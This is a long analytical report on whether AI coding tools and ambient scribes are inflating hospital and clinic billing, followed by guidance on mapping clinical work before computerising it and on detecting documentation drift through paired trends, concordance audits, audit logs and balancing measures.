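By a rough calculation, about five points of the eight-point rise in anaemia diagnoses at the fast-growing hospitals could be catching up with other hospitals, and the remaining three would be overshoot. In early 2025, the other hospitals gave about 13 transfusions per 100 anaemia diagnoses. At that ratio, the fast-growing hospitals' transfusion rate of 1.2% would correspond to an anaemia rate of about 9%, but they reported 12.3%. This assumes that the other hospitals code correctly, which nobody has checked, and rounding in the transfusion rates could move the 9% by almost a point either way.

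The way Wennberg and colleagues grouped the hospitals exaggerates the contrast. They picked the fast-growing group because its diagnoses had grown, and a small maternity unit can have few cases in one quarter and many in another by chance. But the comparison across all the hospitals doesn't depend on the grouping, and there the diagnosis also rose, from 6.8% to 9.3%, while transfusions went from 1.0% to 1.1%.

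Transfusions are also a poor measure of treatment. Most women with anaemia after childbirth don't need a transfusion, and even in the slower-growing hospitals only about one in seven or eight women with the diagnosis had one. Counting transfusions would also miss iron tablets, a repeat blood test or an extra day of observation. The nearly flat transfusion rate is therefore good evidence against a large increase in severe bleeding, but it can't rule out that hospitals were recording mild anaemia that patients really had.

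### Was it AI?

In the brief, Wennberg and colleagues infer the role of AI from timing and don't compare hospitals that used AI tools with hospitals that didn't. They cite surveys showing that hospitals were adopting scribes and coding tools, and list press releases from vendors and their customers, but they don't show that those customers were the hospitals where coding changed.

They describe 2022–23 as a baseline before significant AI adoption, so their own figures don't fit this inference well. In the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of complicated stays rose by 4.6 percentage points between the second quarters of 2022 and 2023, and by 3.7 points over the following year. If AI had been the main cause, we would expect growth to speed up as hospitals adopted it. Something else probably started the rise, though AI may have helped it continue.

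Human reviewers could produce the same pattern. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that not every hospital's documentation team reviews maternity records, and that the teams reviewing them often record anaemia from blood loss, especially after caesareans. A hospital that started reviewing its maternity records might see a sudden jump in the diagnosis without adopting any AI.

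In September 2026 the association published a larger estimate. Hospital bills were more complex in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, and this added $942 million to its insurers' spending on hospital stays over the two years, according to *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. The insurers cover more than 100 million people, so the total comes to a little under $5 per person per year.

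Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Anaemia diagnoses also increased, but transfusions did not. Such diagnoses may come from a single laboratory value, according to the association's published analysis, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Software is good at finding such values, so this pattern fits AI coding somewhat better than it fits a general rise in complexity. But the association didn't name any hospitals or tools in its release, or establish that any particular diagnosis was wrong.

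Its officials' claims are more cautious than the headlines. Luke Chalker, who runs its data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute and that AI tools are "playing a role", Bot Mutiny reports. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, said some of the change may be correct coding, though she thinks upcoding is more likely. She asks why one hospital would diverge from a similar one with similar patients. A new team of human reviewers could explain such a difference.

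The association's March press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, extrapolates to the whole country and gives a still larger figure of about $2.3 billion, mostly outpatient spending, that "may be tied" to aggressive, AI-enabled coding. The estimate rests on the same inference about AI as the September one, so it isn't independent support for it.

### Scribes and office visits

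The evidence is better for AI scribes in outpatient clinics. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton et al., 2026) compared 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't, over nearly 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. It measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price doctors' work.

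Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week than non-adopters (5.8%), which would be worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's rates. They also had 0.80 more visits a week (2.8%). Insurers denied the same share of claims in both groups.

If an extra visit is worth about as much as any other, the extra visits account for just under half of the additional units. The rest, worth roughly $1,600 a year per physician, came from billing slightly more for each visit. DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) puts this increase at 0.04 units a visit. Some of the increase may reflect extra work, since the researchers couldn't tell whether physicians were providing more services or coding more fully.

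This study had a proper comparison group, and all its data date from after Medicare changed the rules for office visits in 2021, so that change can't easily explain the difference. But UCSF notes that the adopters were volunteers in a single health system. Doctors who are keen to try new software may also code more thoroughly.

The unchanged denial rate is weak evidence that billing is still accurate, because a fuller note is more likely to pass an insurer's check whether or not the care has changed. However, researchers at Stanford concluded that scribes can raise revenue "without compromising billing integrity", in an editorial quoted in Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*.

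Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* reports much larger changes but is weaker evidence about AI. It covers six health systems that had publicly announced AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at level four or five rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, reaching 80% at one system. The share for established-patient visits rose by 7 to 12 points.

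Trilliant had no comparison group, and most of the seven years came before scribes were common. Trilliant acknowledges that the period includes the 2021 rule change, and Apathy and colleagues had found that a larger share of visits was billed at the top level within months of that change. Trilliant's earlier research found that billing levels were also rising elsewhere, with level four visits by established patients growing from 38.5% to 45.0% of the total in physicians' offices between 2018 and 2023.

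Comparing 2021 with 2024 avoids much of the effect of the rule change. Between those years, high-level billing for established patients at the six systems rose in every broad category of diagnosis, from 63.1% to 72.6% for mental disorders but only from 39.7% to 41.8% for skin diseases. Without a comparison to similar systems that had no scribes, we still can't tell how much of the increase the scribes caused.

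Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a health system that earned $1,004 more per clinician per month after introducing a scribe, about four times San Francisco's gain. The figure comes from a report on customers' financial returns that Suki, the scribe's maker, distributes, so it is probably not typical. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) repeated it in October. DHI also describes Riverside Health in Virginia, where clinicians using a scribe recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that raise insurers' risk-adjusted payments. Without a review of the charts, we can't tell whether that increase reflects better recording or inflation.

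### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It says the population is getting older, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. Moving simpler cases out can make the average hospital patient sicker even if no individual becomes sicker. But this explains little about childbirth, which has largely stayed in hospitals, and ageing can't explain why anaemia diagnoses tripled in some maternity wards and hardly changed in others.

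As further evidence, the hospitals cite a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, which they describe as a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is the average payment weight of the diagnosis-related groups that hospitals bill, so it would also rise if patients were no sicker and hospitals only coded their conditions more fully.

LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that vendors argue their tools correct years of under-documentation. This is plausible, since Lin and Joiner's audits had already suggested that electronic records helped hospitals recover money they were owed, and the maternity figures suggest that some hospitals had been missing many cases of anaemia.

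Trilliant makes a similar case and adds that fraud is unlikely, because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. That may be right about fraud, but bills can become inflated without any conspiracy, because the hospitals all face similar payment rules and buy software from companies that advertise its return on investment.

An accurate diagnosis can also raise the bill without changing the care. Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals used to miss, but that others "clinically just don't really matter". The woman with the iron tablets, for example, does have anaemia, but recording it makes no difference to her treatment.

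The Peterson institute warns that AI coding would push up costs even if it were accurate. The reason is that when hospitals start to include milder cases among complicated stays, the average patient in that group becomes cheaper to treat, but insurers keep paying the old price, which is now too high, until somebody recalculates it.

False diagnoses can also do clinical harm. Vanessa Moldovan, who works for a company that sells AI billing software, told CNBC that she opposes fully autonomous coding, partly because proposed diagnoses can end up in the patient's medical record. A doctor planning the woman's next delivery might prepare for a serious haemorrhage because of a diagnosis nobody had confirmed.

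The hospitals accuse insurers of the same thing. Private Medicare insurers are also paid partly by diagnosis, and the American Hospital Association cites MedPAC's 2025 finding that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to them. That is far more than the $2.3 billion the insurers blame on hospitals' AI. The finding suggests that paying by diagnosis produces more diagnoses whoever receives the money, though it doesn't show that hospitals code accurately. The dispute is also a reason to be wary of research by either side.

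### How insurers are responding

Some insurers have started to lower doctors' bills automatically. DHI reports that in October 2025 Cigna began reducing many mid- and high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. According to the Peterson institute, other insurers compare each doctor's billing levels with those of colleagues who have similar patients.

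Hospitals call this *downcoding* and object that insurers often do it without reading the record. Hospitals can appeal, and the American Hospital Association says insurers often reverse their decisions, but each appeal takes staff time. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors and state regulators objected. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

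Across-the-board cuts also fall on doctors who never used AI to raise their bills. The Peterson institute notes that hospitals without these tools tend to be smaller, more rural and independent. A country doctor who treats complicated patients but writes brief notes could lose money from such cuts, which would give her a reason to buy an AI scribe. Whaley calls the result an "administrative arms race", in which both sides spend heavily on technology unrelated to patient care.

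People in the industry mostly expect AI to raise costs for now. The Peterson institute reached that conclusion after a private workshop in January 2026 with hospital executives, insurers, developers and federal officials. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing before it eventually saves money, according to *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026).

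In a PwC survey of actuaries at 27 health plans, nearly 70% ranked AI documentation and coding among the top three pressures on costs in 2027. But PwC ranks these pressures by how far they depart from past trends, not by their size in dollars. Labour, supplies and patients' overall use of care still account for more of the expected increase. The workshop and the survey show what well-informed people believe, but they don't measure how much AI has added to costs.

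### Telling accurate capture from inflation

A better audit would compare charts from before and after a hospital introduced the tool, without telling reviewers which were which. It would also include patients with no recorded diagnosis, to find cases the hospital had missed. If the tool mainly corrects under-documentation, reviewers should find fewer missed cases after its introduction and no increase in unsupported diagnoses. The brief on the insurer's maternity audit doesn't allow this test, because it reports only how many cases failed at a single hospital system.

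Finding out whether AI is responsible requires comparing care with and without the tool. A hospital group that introduces a scribe in stages can compare clinics that have it with those still waiting. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) uses a staggered introduction of this kind at a large academic health network. A hospital could go further and show a coding tool's suggestions for a randomly chosen half of stays. Any difference in billing would then come from the suggestions, and a chart review could establish how many of the extra diagnoses were true.

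An easier check is to compare diagnoses that raise the payment with equally common ones that don't, such as high blood pressure. Software that only makes records more complete should increase both. If only the first kind increases, the hospital is using the tool to find revenue, though those diagnoses may still be correct.

Insurers and policymakers could also change the payments. Participants in the Peterson workshop suggested requiring hospitals to disclose when AI helped with coding, and generally supported adjusting prices to offset the rise in billing. The price adjustment would remove some of the gain from adding mild cases, but it would also take money from a hospital whose patients really had become sicker.

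Wennberg and colleagues want clearer rules that tie the severity of a diagnosis to objective clinical signs and to treatment. Clinical signs, such as a minimum fall in haemoglobin, seem the safer basis for payment. If insurers paid the higher rate only for women who had a transfusion, a hospital would earn more by giving blood to a woman who needed only iron tablets.

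## What should be found out before the work is rebuilt?

Before a hospital computerises a task, it should find out what the task achieves besides its official result, decide which of those things to keep, and measure them while people still work the old way. A few members of staff can do a useful version of this in an afternoon, but they will miss things. In two tests, formal risk analyses overlooked the failures behind 34% and 41% of recorded incidents.

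### Why the written procedure isn't enough

Many hospital tasks already have a written procedure, but software designers also need to know how staff actually do the work. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, explains why the procedure isn't enough. He distinguishes *work as imagined*, how people assume a job goes or ought to go, from *work as done*, what actually happens. A nurse who plans her own shift soon notices if the plan isn't working and changes it, but someone who plans other people's work from an office, often with outdated information, doesn't get that feedback.

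In *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, McMillan (2026) compared the written procedures for giving drugs by infusion at a British veterinary hospital with staff's accounts of the work. The procedures had seven steps, but a survey of 45 staff produced a map of 43 connected activities. Some of that difference is finer detail. The more important difference is that staff often couldn't use the dose calculator or get a colleague to double-check the dose, especially in emergencies and at night. A designer who relied on the written procedures would assume that every dose had both checks.

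Hollnagel thinks no procedure can describe work completely, because staffing, equipment and demand keep changing. He doesn't want managers either to force staff back to the procedure or to rewrite it to match whatever staff do. An inventory of the work should record both the shortcuts that are dangerous and those that are the only way to treat a patient in time.

### Taking the inventory

The first step is to shadow the people who do the work, including at night and at weekends. Observers can catch problems that nobody would think to mention. The US-government-funded *Guide to Reducing Unintended Consequences of Electronic Health Records* (Jones, Koppel and colleagues, 2011) describes a hospital that bought computers on wheels for use at the bedside. In rooms with two beds, the computers wouldn't fit past the first one, which the hospital would have discovered if someone had spent an hour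 measuring the rooms with a nurse.

People behave differently when someone is watching, so the hospital should also interview them. Experts who describe a procedure from memory tend to skip many of its steps, particularly the decisions. *Cognitive task analysis* is an interview method that recovers some of the missing steps by asking experts what they noticed and decided at each point. The questions work better when they are about a specific recent patient than about patients in general.

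Interviews can also reveal people the procedure leaves out. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* looked at how two hospitals manage blood thinners around surgery. The written process listed ten roles but not the ward doctor, who turned out to be involved at both hospitals.

The next step is to follow each document or conversation to everyone who uses it. Vinkhuyzen, Plurkowski and David (2012), in *Implementing EMRs*, did this at a clinic that was replacing paper reports from outside the clinic with scans. Clerks used to stick a flag on the side of each page that a doctor had to sign. After she signed, they moved the flag to the top, so that when she opened the chart in the examination room, she saw immediately that she still had to discuss the result with the patient.

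When scanning ended most of the filing, the flags disappeared too. Doctors now had to search the record for reports that had arrived since the last visit. When they were busy, many preferred to go straight in to the patient, which made them more likely to forget to discuss a result. If the clinic had asked only the clerks about filing, they would have described tedious work that a scanner could replace.

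A document can have users its designers never intended. Pharmacists, for example, have left notes on paper drug charts to help nurses or nudge doctors towards a different prescription, according to *Pharmacist-Physician Communications in a Highly Computerised Hospital*.

At each step, the observer should ask who learns something, who could object, and what people notice just by being there. *Where the rubber meets the road* (Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel, 2015) has a longer list of questions, including who needs the result of a step and whether they agree that it is what they need.

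Exceptions belong in the inventory too. Van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner interviewed 63 staff on Dutch wards about checking patients' medicines at discharge and found that one ward's practice varied at weekends (*Enhancing team process improvement*, 2026). A team that observed the ward only from Monday to Friday would have missed this.

The hospital should not leave the inventory to the people running the project. Trocin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How do Unintended Consequences Emerge from EHR Implementation?*, define a consequence as unintended if the system's designers and implementers didn't plan or expect it. They chose this definition partly because those groups' intentions are the best documented. That makes sense for research, but a hospital also needs to hear from people whose intentions were not documented.

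### An urgent antibiotic

Suppose an elderly man has a fever and falling blood pressure two days after an operation. A doctor examines him, suspects a serious infection, and tells the nurse beside her to give him 400 milligrams of gentamicin intravenously right away.

Officially, this exchange produces an order consisting of a patient, a drug, a dose, a route and a time, and an analyst who looked only at the chart would design a field for each of the five.

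But the nurse also learns that the patient is getting worse, and hears how worried the doctor is. The nurse can object that the patient has hardly passed urine since midnight, which matters because gentamicin can harm the kidneys. The doctor is still at the bedside, so she can look at him again and change the drug. His daughter hears the plan and may remember that he once reacted badly to an antibiotic. The doctor sees the nurse go to fetch the drug.

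| What the spoken order provides | If the doctor types it on another floor |
|---|---|
| Drug, dose, route and time | Kept, with no risk of mishearing |
| The nurse knows to act now | Kept only if something alerts the nurse |
| The nurse learns that the patient is worse | Mostly lost, though the drug is a clue |
| The nurse can question the dose | Harder, because the nurse has to find the doctor |
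| The doctor can look at the patient again | Lost |
| The family hears the plan | Lost unless somebody tells them |
| The doctor knows that someone is fetching the drug | Lost unless the system reports it |

The last row covers what went wrong for the man Abramson and Kaushal describe, whose doctor and pharmacist both thought he was getting his antibiotics. Jones and colleagues warn that errors can also get through when an order reaches the pharmacy without going through a nurse or clerk.

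The inventory should also include the advantages of typing. The software can check the patient's allergies and compare the dose with his latest kidney test, and may do so more reliably than a tired nurse. But it can't take account of the missing urine if nobody has recorded it.

Most of the losses happen because the doctor is somewhere else, so she could avoid them by typing the order at the bedside. But *The impact of electronic prescribing systems on healthcare professionals’ working practices*, a review, describes hospitals where doctors couldn't enter orders at the bedside and had to remember them or scribble them down until they reached a computer. The review's mixed findings on communication also suggest that the table shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Of 12 papers on the subject, three reported harm, two improvement and two no significant difference, while the other five reported that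 staff preferred to talk.

### Specify it, protect it or give it up

The hospital can write each function in the table into the specification, protect it with a minimum level, or knowingly give it up.

Specification suits functions that a designer can state exactly. For example, the system could send urgent orders to the nurse's phone and warn the doctor if nobody accepts one within five minutes. The hospital could also specify who types the orders. Kazemi, Fors and colleagues compared order entry by doctors with an arrangement that involved nurses in *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* (2010). The arrangement was meant to spare doctors some typing, but it would also keep a nurse in the process.

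A minimum is better for something like the chance to object, which a form would probably reduce to a ticked box. The hospital could require doctors to tell a nurse about every urgent drug order, in person or by phone, without specifying what they should say to each other. The emergency department in Minneapolis had a similar safeguard, since its doctors could still order life-saving drugs aloud. Staff have to spend time meeting a minimum, and somebody has to check that they do.

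Some functions aren't worth preserving. A doctor who orders a laxative from another floor misses a chance to see the patient, and the hospital may reasonably accept that. It should record what it gave up, who agreed, and what would justify reversing the decision. If nurses complain a year later, managers can then check whether the loss was deliberate.

The people who would bear the loss should have a say in the choice. When the wheeled computers didn't fit, the hospital responded with a slimmer version without drawers. Nobody had consulted the nurses, who kept their supplies in the drawers.

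### Measuring before the launch

Once the old way of working has gone, nobody can measure it, and people's complaints are a poor substitute for measurements. At the clinic that started scanning, several doctors complained at first but had mostly stopped about six months later. A survey at that point might have found little wrong, even though the extra work was still there and some doctors were coming in early or staying late to do it.

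Jones and colleagues tell hospitals to choose their measures of success in advance. Their suggested measures for monitoring order entry include the share of orders entered electronically, the share of alerts that doctors override, and how often the system is running. None of these would show whether patients were waiting longer for antibiotics, and most have no equivalent in a paper system.

A baseline needs measures that can be used under both systems. For the antibiotic, the hospital could record the minutes from the doctor's decision to the first dose, and how often the nurse had spoken to the doctor about it. It could also ask the nurse why the patient needs the drug and compare the answer with the doctor's. Someone will have to collect some of this by observing and timing work on the ward. The measurements should cover several months so that a busy winter isn't mistaken for an effect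 of the software.

### Switching one ward at a time

Even a good baseline can't separate the effects of the new system from those of everything else that changes at the same time, but a staggered rollout can help. *Applying a multidisciplinary intervention for drug adequacy in an intermediate care hospital*, the plan for a trial in five hospital wards, describes the usual design. All the wards start without the change and then adopt it in random order at fixed times, so those still waiting serve as a comparison group. The Wisconsin trial of AI scribes used a similar design.

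Suppose two of a hospital's five wards have switched to typed orders, and their average wait for an urgent antibiotic has risen from 60 minutes to 85. Over the same period, the wait in the three wards still using paper has risen from 60 minutes to 70, perhaps because flu has filled the hospital. The best estimate of the software's effect is therefore an extra 15 minutes, rather than the 25 that a before-and-after study of the two wards would give. It matters that wards switch in random order, because the keenest or calmest might otherwise go first.

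This design has limits. With only five wards, one bad month in one of them can distort the result. If the hospital centralises its pharmacy on the day the first ward switches, every ward is affected and the comparison fails. Running paper and electronic orders side by side also creates risks. Once the last ward has switched, no comparison group remains for measuring losses that take years to appear.

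A staggered trial can also fail. In *Can using the functional resonance analysis method*, van Dijk, Meulman and colleagues (2021) planned one to test whether comparing procedures with practice makes hospitals safer. But during the pandemic, wards joined when they had time instead of in random order. The researchers gave up on measuring the effect on safety, so that question is still open.

### How much do these methods find?

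Clay-Williams and colleagues tried the approach on two intensive care guidelines that looked ready to use. The Danish guideline was meant to make patients and relatives feel secure about a move to an ordinary ward. In a 90-minute meeting, staff mapped its nine functions and found that none served this purpose. The Australian guideline, a plan for managing intensive care beds, lacked a step for offering spare beds to surgical patients when the unit was quiet. The approach exposed both problems before launch and with little effort, but this doesn't show that patients did better as a result.

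We can test a risk analysis against actual incidents. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, a panel lists the ways each step could fail and scores each failure. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, asked two hospital panels to do this for gentamicin and another antibiotic. The panels had identified the types of failure behind 13 of 22 reported incidents. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common failure in the reports, and neither panel had listed them. Yet both had mapped the main steps correctly, so an accurate map doesn't guarantee that people will see what can go wrong. In radiotherapy, *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* found that the people doing a similar exercise had not anticipated 13 of 38 incidents.

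A hospital deciding which functions to protect also shouldn't rely on the panels' total scores. These multiply ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, so a mild, frequent failure (3 × 8 × 8) gets the same 192 points as a serious, rarer one (8 × 3 × 8).

Different methods find different problems. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), two groups of five people examined the same blood-thinner service. One group spent two hours asking "what if?" and found 61 risks, while the other spent six hours on a more formal analysis and found 72. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. Two short sessions with different people may therefore find more risks for the time spent than one long session.

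The more thorough methods take a lot of time. McMillan's analysis took about 40 hours, not counting the time staff spent on the survey, and Vinkhuyzen and colleagues observed their clinic on 21 days and recorded more than 150 hours of video. No hospital can do this for every task, so it makes sense to save such methods for urgent or dangerous work that involves several professions and to hold a short meeting about the rest. Staff also need time to act on what they find. Eight of the nine Dutch wards proposed improvements, but only one wrote an action plan.

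A more basic objection is that no inventory can be complete. Deutsch (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, calls full understanding of the work unattainable, and recommends combining observation, records and simulation because each misses different things. An incomplete list is still useful, but it can give managers too much confidence. Jones and colleagues describe a large health system that tested a software update for a year at several sites. After the launch, some patients received intravenous drugs for longer than they needed, because the update had moved orders to stop a drug away from the top of the screen, where nurses were used to finding them. Someone shadowing the nurses might have noticed where they looked without seeing a reason to record it.

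## How can drift be detected once the system is running?

A hospital can detect some kinds of drift in data it already holds, by comparing what its staff record with something the recording system can't easily change. Other kinds show up only if somebody watches a visit, asks a nurse why she keeps notes on paper, or switches the software off for a morning. All of these tests can give wrong answers, but in different ways, so it helps to run more than one.

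### Paired trends

A paired-trend test follows two measures of the same thing over several years. One comes from what staff write or code, and the other from something they have less reason or ability to change. The insurers used this kind of test when they compared anaemia diagnoses with blood transfusions. A better example concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

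Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims Data*, tracked sepsis over 7.8 million American hospital stays between 2009 and 2014. They first counted patients whose bills carried a code for severe sepsis or septic shock. Then, without using the codes, they counted patients who had a blood culture, at least four days of new antibiotics (fewer if they died or left for a hospice or another hospital first), and signs of a failing organ at about the same time. Those signs included being put on a ventilator and a doubling of creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function.

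Sepsis rose by 10.3% a year according to billing codes, which compounds to 63% over five years, but by 0.6% a year according to clinical signs (confidence interval −2.3% to 3.5%). Deaths also fell about twice as fast among patients with the codes as among patients with the signs. Hospitals were probably giving the code to milder cases, which would explain both differences. Someone who had only the bills would have concluded instead that sepsis was spreading quickly and that hospitals were getting much better at treating it.

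Physicians on the research team read 510 patients' records without seeing the codes, and judged that about 75% of patients with a sepsis code had sepsis. But the codes identified only 32% of the patients who had it, so hospitals could have recorded many more cases without exaggerating. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* found a similar shortfall in 2019, when sepsis affected an estimated 4.1% of hospital patients based on record review, but only 1.0% to 1.4% based on codes.

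To interpret a gap between the two trends, a hospital therefore has to read some charts from the beginning and the end of the period.

| Codes | Clinical signs | Chart review | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Codes as valid as before | Patients are sicker |
| Up | Flat | Codes as valid as before, fewer missed cases | Better recording |
| Up | Flat | More codes without support | Inflation |
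| Up | Flat | Fewer missed cases and more codes without support | Both at once |
| Down | Up | More missed cases | Worse recording |

Better recording and looser standards can easily occur together. Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction*, studied patients with suspected infections at two Boston hospitals. In 2005, 59.3% of the patients whose blood tests clearly showed acute kidney failure had a code for it, and by 2013, 87.5% did. Over the same years, the share of patients with the code whose tests clearly showed kidney failure fell from 65.2% to 41.5%. Auditors who checked only for missed cases or only for unsupported codes would have reached opposite conclusions about whether coding had improved.

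The Boston researchers deliberately chose strict thresholds, so a patient who didn't meet them could still have had a milder kidney injury. Their figures show that doctors or coders began to use the diagnosis more freely, but not whether the old standard or the new one was right.

Codes can also lag behind the illness, and a hospital that looks only for inflation would miss this. In Hong Kong, sepsis measured by clinical data rose by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018, while explicit sepsis codes fell by 4.0% a year, according to *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong Between 2009 and 2018*.

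A single hospital can run the test, because it mainly needs an analyst and some doctors' time to read charts. *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, sepsis, and medical coding of sepsis* (Thomas, Jafarzadeh and colleagues, 2015) reports the trend comparison for a hospital in St. Louis, using admissions from the first week of each month. Sepsis codes rose by 9.7% a year, while sepsis identified by clinical signs fell by 5.7% a year. The clinical definition required bacteria in the blood, which only a fraction of sepsis patients have, so sepsis may not have fallen among the rest. The average number of diagnosis codes per admission grew by 16.6% a year, which suggests that the hospital was recording more diagnoses in general.

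Paired trends fail when the supposedly stable measure also changes. Doctors were testing more patients for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients, and so they found more high results. Rhee and colleagues expected this and decided in advance to leave lactate out of their main trend. When they included it, sepsis measured by clinical signs appeared to rise by 3.5% a year.

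AI coding tools could make this problem worse. If the software prompts a doctor to order a test that would support a diagnosis, codes and clinical signs will rise together, and patients will wrongly appear sicker in the table. A hospital should therefore also track how often its staff order the test.

The method also works outside billing. A hospital could phone a sample of families, ask whether the doctor explained the plan to them, and compare the share who say yes with the share of notes stating that the doctor did. If the share of notes rises and the share of families doesn't, the sentence has probably become part of a template.

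### Concordance audits

A concordance audit checks the record against an independent observation of what happened. It is the most direct way to find out whether notes describe work that nobody did. Berdahl and colleagues found such notes in two emergency departments. These audits are expensive because detecting a change requires observing many visits.

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its notes have become less accurate since it bought an AI scribe. An observer sits in on a sample of visits and ticks off everything the doctor examines. Afterwards, someone draws one examination finding at random from each note and checks it against the observer's list. Before the scribe, 80% of these findings matched the list, and the clinic wants to be able to detect a fall to 70%.

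With the usual standards (a 5% two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size), the number of visits needed in each period is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 293,

where 0.75 is the average of the two rates. This assumes that every visit is independent, but visits with the same doctor tend to resemble one another. If the observer attends ten visits per doctor and the correlation between them is 0.05, the clinic has to multiply by 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. It then needs about 425 visits in each period, or 43 doctors with ten visits each.

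Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Finding a fall from 80% to 75% would take nearly 1,600 visits in each period under the same assumptions. If accuracy slips by two points a year, an audit that compares each year with the year before will almost never detect the decline, so the clinic should keep comparing each year with the original baseline.

*Study design and ethical considerations related to using direct observation to evaluate physician behavior* (Berdahl and Schriger, 2020) describes what such an audit involves. The researchers aimed to observe 240 encounters at two hospitals, and collecting the data took nearly two years. Physicians would have been expensive observers and might have made their colleagues behave differently, so the researchers trained 25 undergraduates and kept the ten who scored best. Two observers attended 53 of the encounters so that the team could check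 whether their observations agreed.

When the doctors learned that the researchers had misled them about the study's purpose, several felt betrayed, and some feared legal trouble. One of Berdahl's mentors had warned him that the project would be "career suicide". A hospital can't and shouldn't deceive its own staff like this every year. Instead, it could tell them that it conducts audits, but not which visits or which parts of the note it will check.

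A clinic can also send actors to ordinary appointments under false names. It knows exactly what each actor said, and it can repeat the same case every year. Berdahl and Schriger think this may suit clinics that work by appointment. The American professional body for emergency medicine opposes the method in emergency departments because a fictitious patient can delay care for a real one. Actors also can't produce an abnormal heartbeat, so the method is better for checking conversations than examinations.

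AI scribes could make part of the audit much cheaper, since they already record the visit. With patients' consent, a hospital could keep a random sample of recordings and have someone compare them with the signed notes. The reviewer should listen to the audio rather than read the scribe's transcript, because a mistake in the transcript will usually be in the note as well. She should also look for things the patient said that the note leaves out, since checking only the documented findings would miss them. A recording still can't confirm parts of the physical exam, such as whether the doctor looked in the patient's ears.

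### Audit logs

A hospital can use audit logs to measure work without sending observers. In *Emerging Domains for Measuring Health Care Delivery With Electronic Health Record Metadata*, Tawfik, Rule and colleagues propose using the logs to measure more than the time doctors spend on screen. Logs can also show which clinicians work on the same patients, how often they work together again, what sequence of steps people take to complete a task, and how often a doctor switches between tasks.

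These measures could reveal drift early, but they can be hard to interpret. The log doesn't record a doctor and a nurse talking beside a patient's bed. If they send each other messages instead, a teamwork score based on messages will go up. Once a clinic has AI scribes, a period with no logged activity may mean that the doctor is listening to her patient or that she has left the room.

Interruptions are hard to measure for the same reason, since many happen away from the computer. It is also hard to tell from a string of clicks which task a clinician was doing. Researchers have checked few log-based measures of mental load against established instruments such as questionnaires. Tawfik and colleagues expect some measures to need recalibrating as generative AI changes how people use the record.

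Changes in staff can look like changes in the work. Tawfik and colleagues cite studies by two of the largest vendors suggesting that clinicians differ far more from one another than organisations do. A hospital should therefore follow the same clinicians over time. But drift can also enter through new recruits, so the hospital should separately compare each year's recruits with earlier recruits at the same point in their employment.

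Logs are useful for deciding where to send an observer. If doctors on one ward suddenly start switching between patients' records twice as often, a few hours of shadowing should show whether they are overloaded or have changed the order of their rounds.

### Balancing measures

A balancing measure is something an organisation watches because an improvement elsewhere might make it worse. Discharges to hospices, which care for dying people, are an example from the sepsis study. Among patients with clinical signs of sepsis, these discharges rose by 6.3% a year while deaths in hospital fell by 3.3% a year. The combined rate of death or discharge to a hospice did not change significantly.

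A hospital that tracked only deaths on its own premises would have thought it was saving more lives, when much of the change may have been in where people died. Dying in a hospice instead may well be better for patients, but it doesn't mean that more of them survived.

To choose balancing measures, a hospital can ask what staff would neglect if they cared only about the target.

| The hospital wants | It should also watch |
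|---|---|
| Less time spent writing notes | Facts from the visit that are missing from the note |
| More orders entered electronically | Minutes from the doctor's decision to the first dose |
| Faster replies to patients' messages | How often patients have to ask again |
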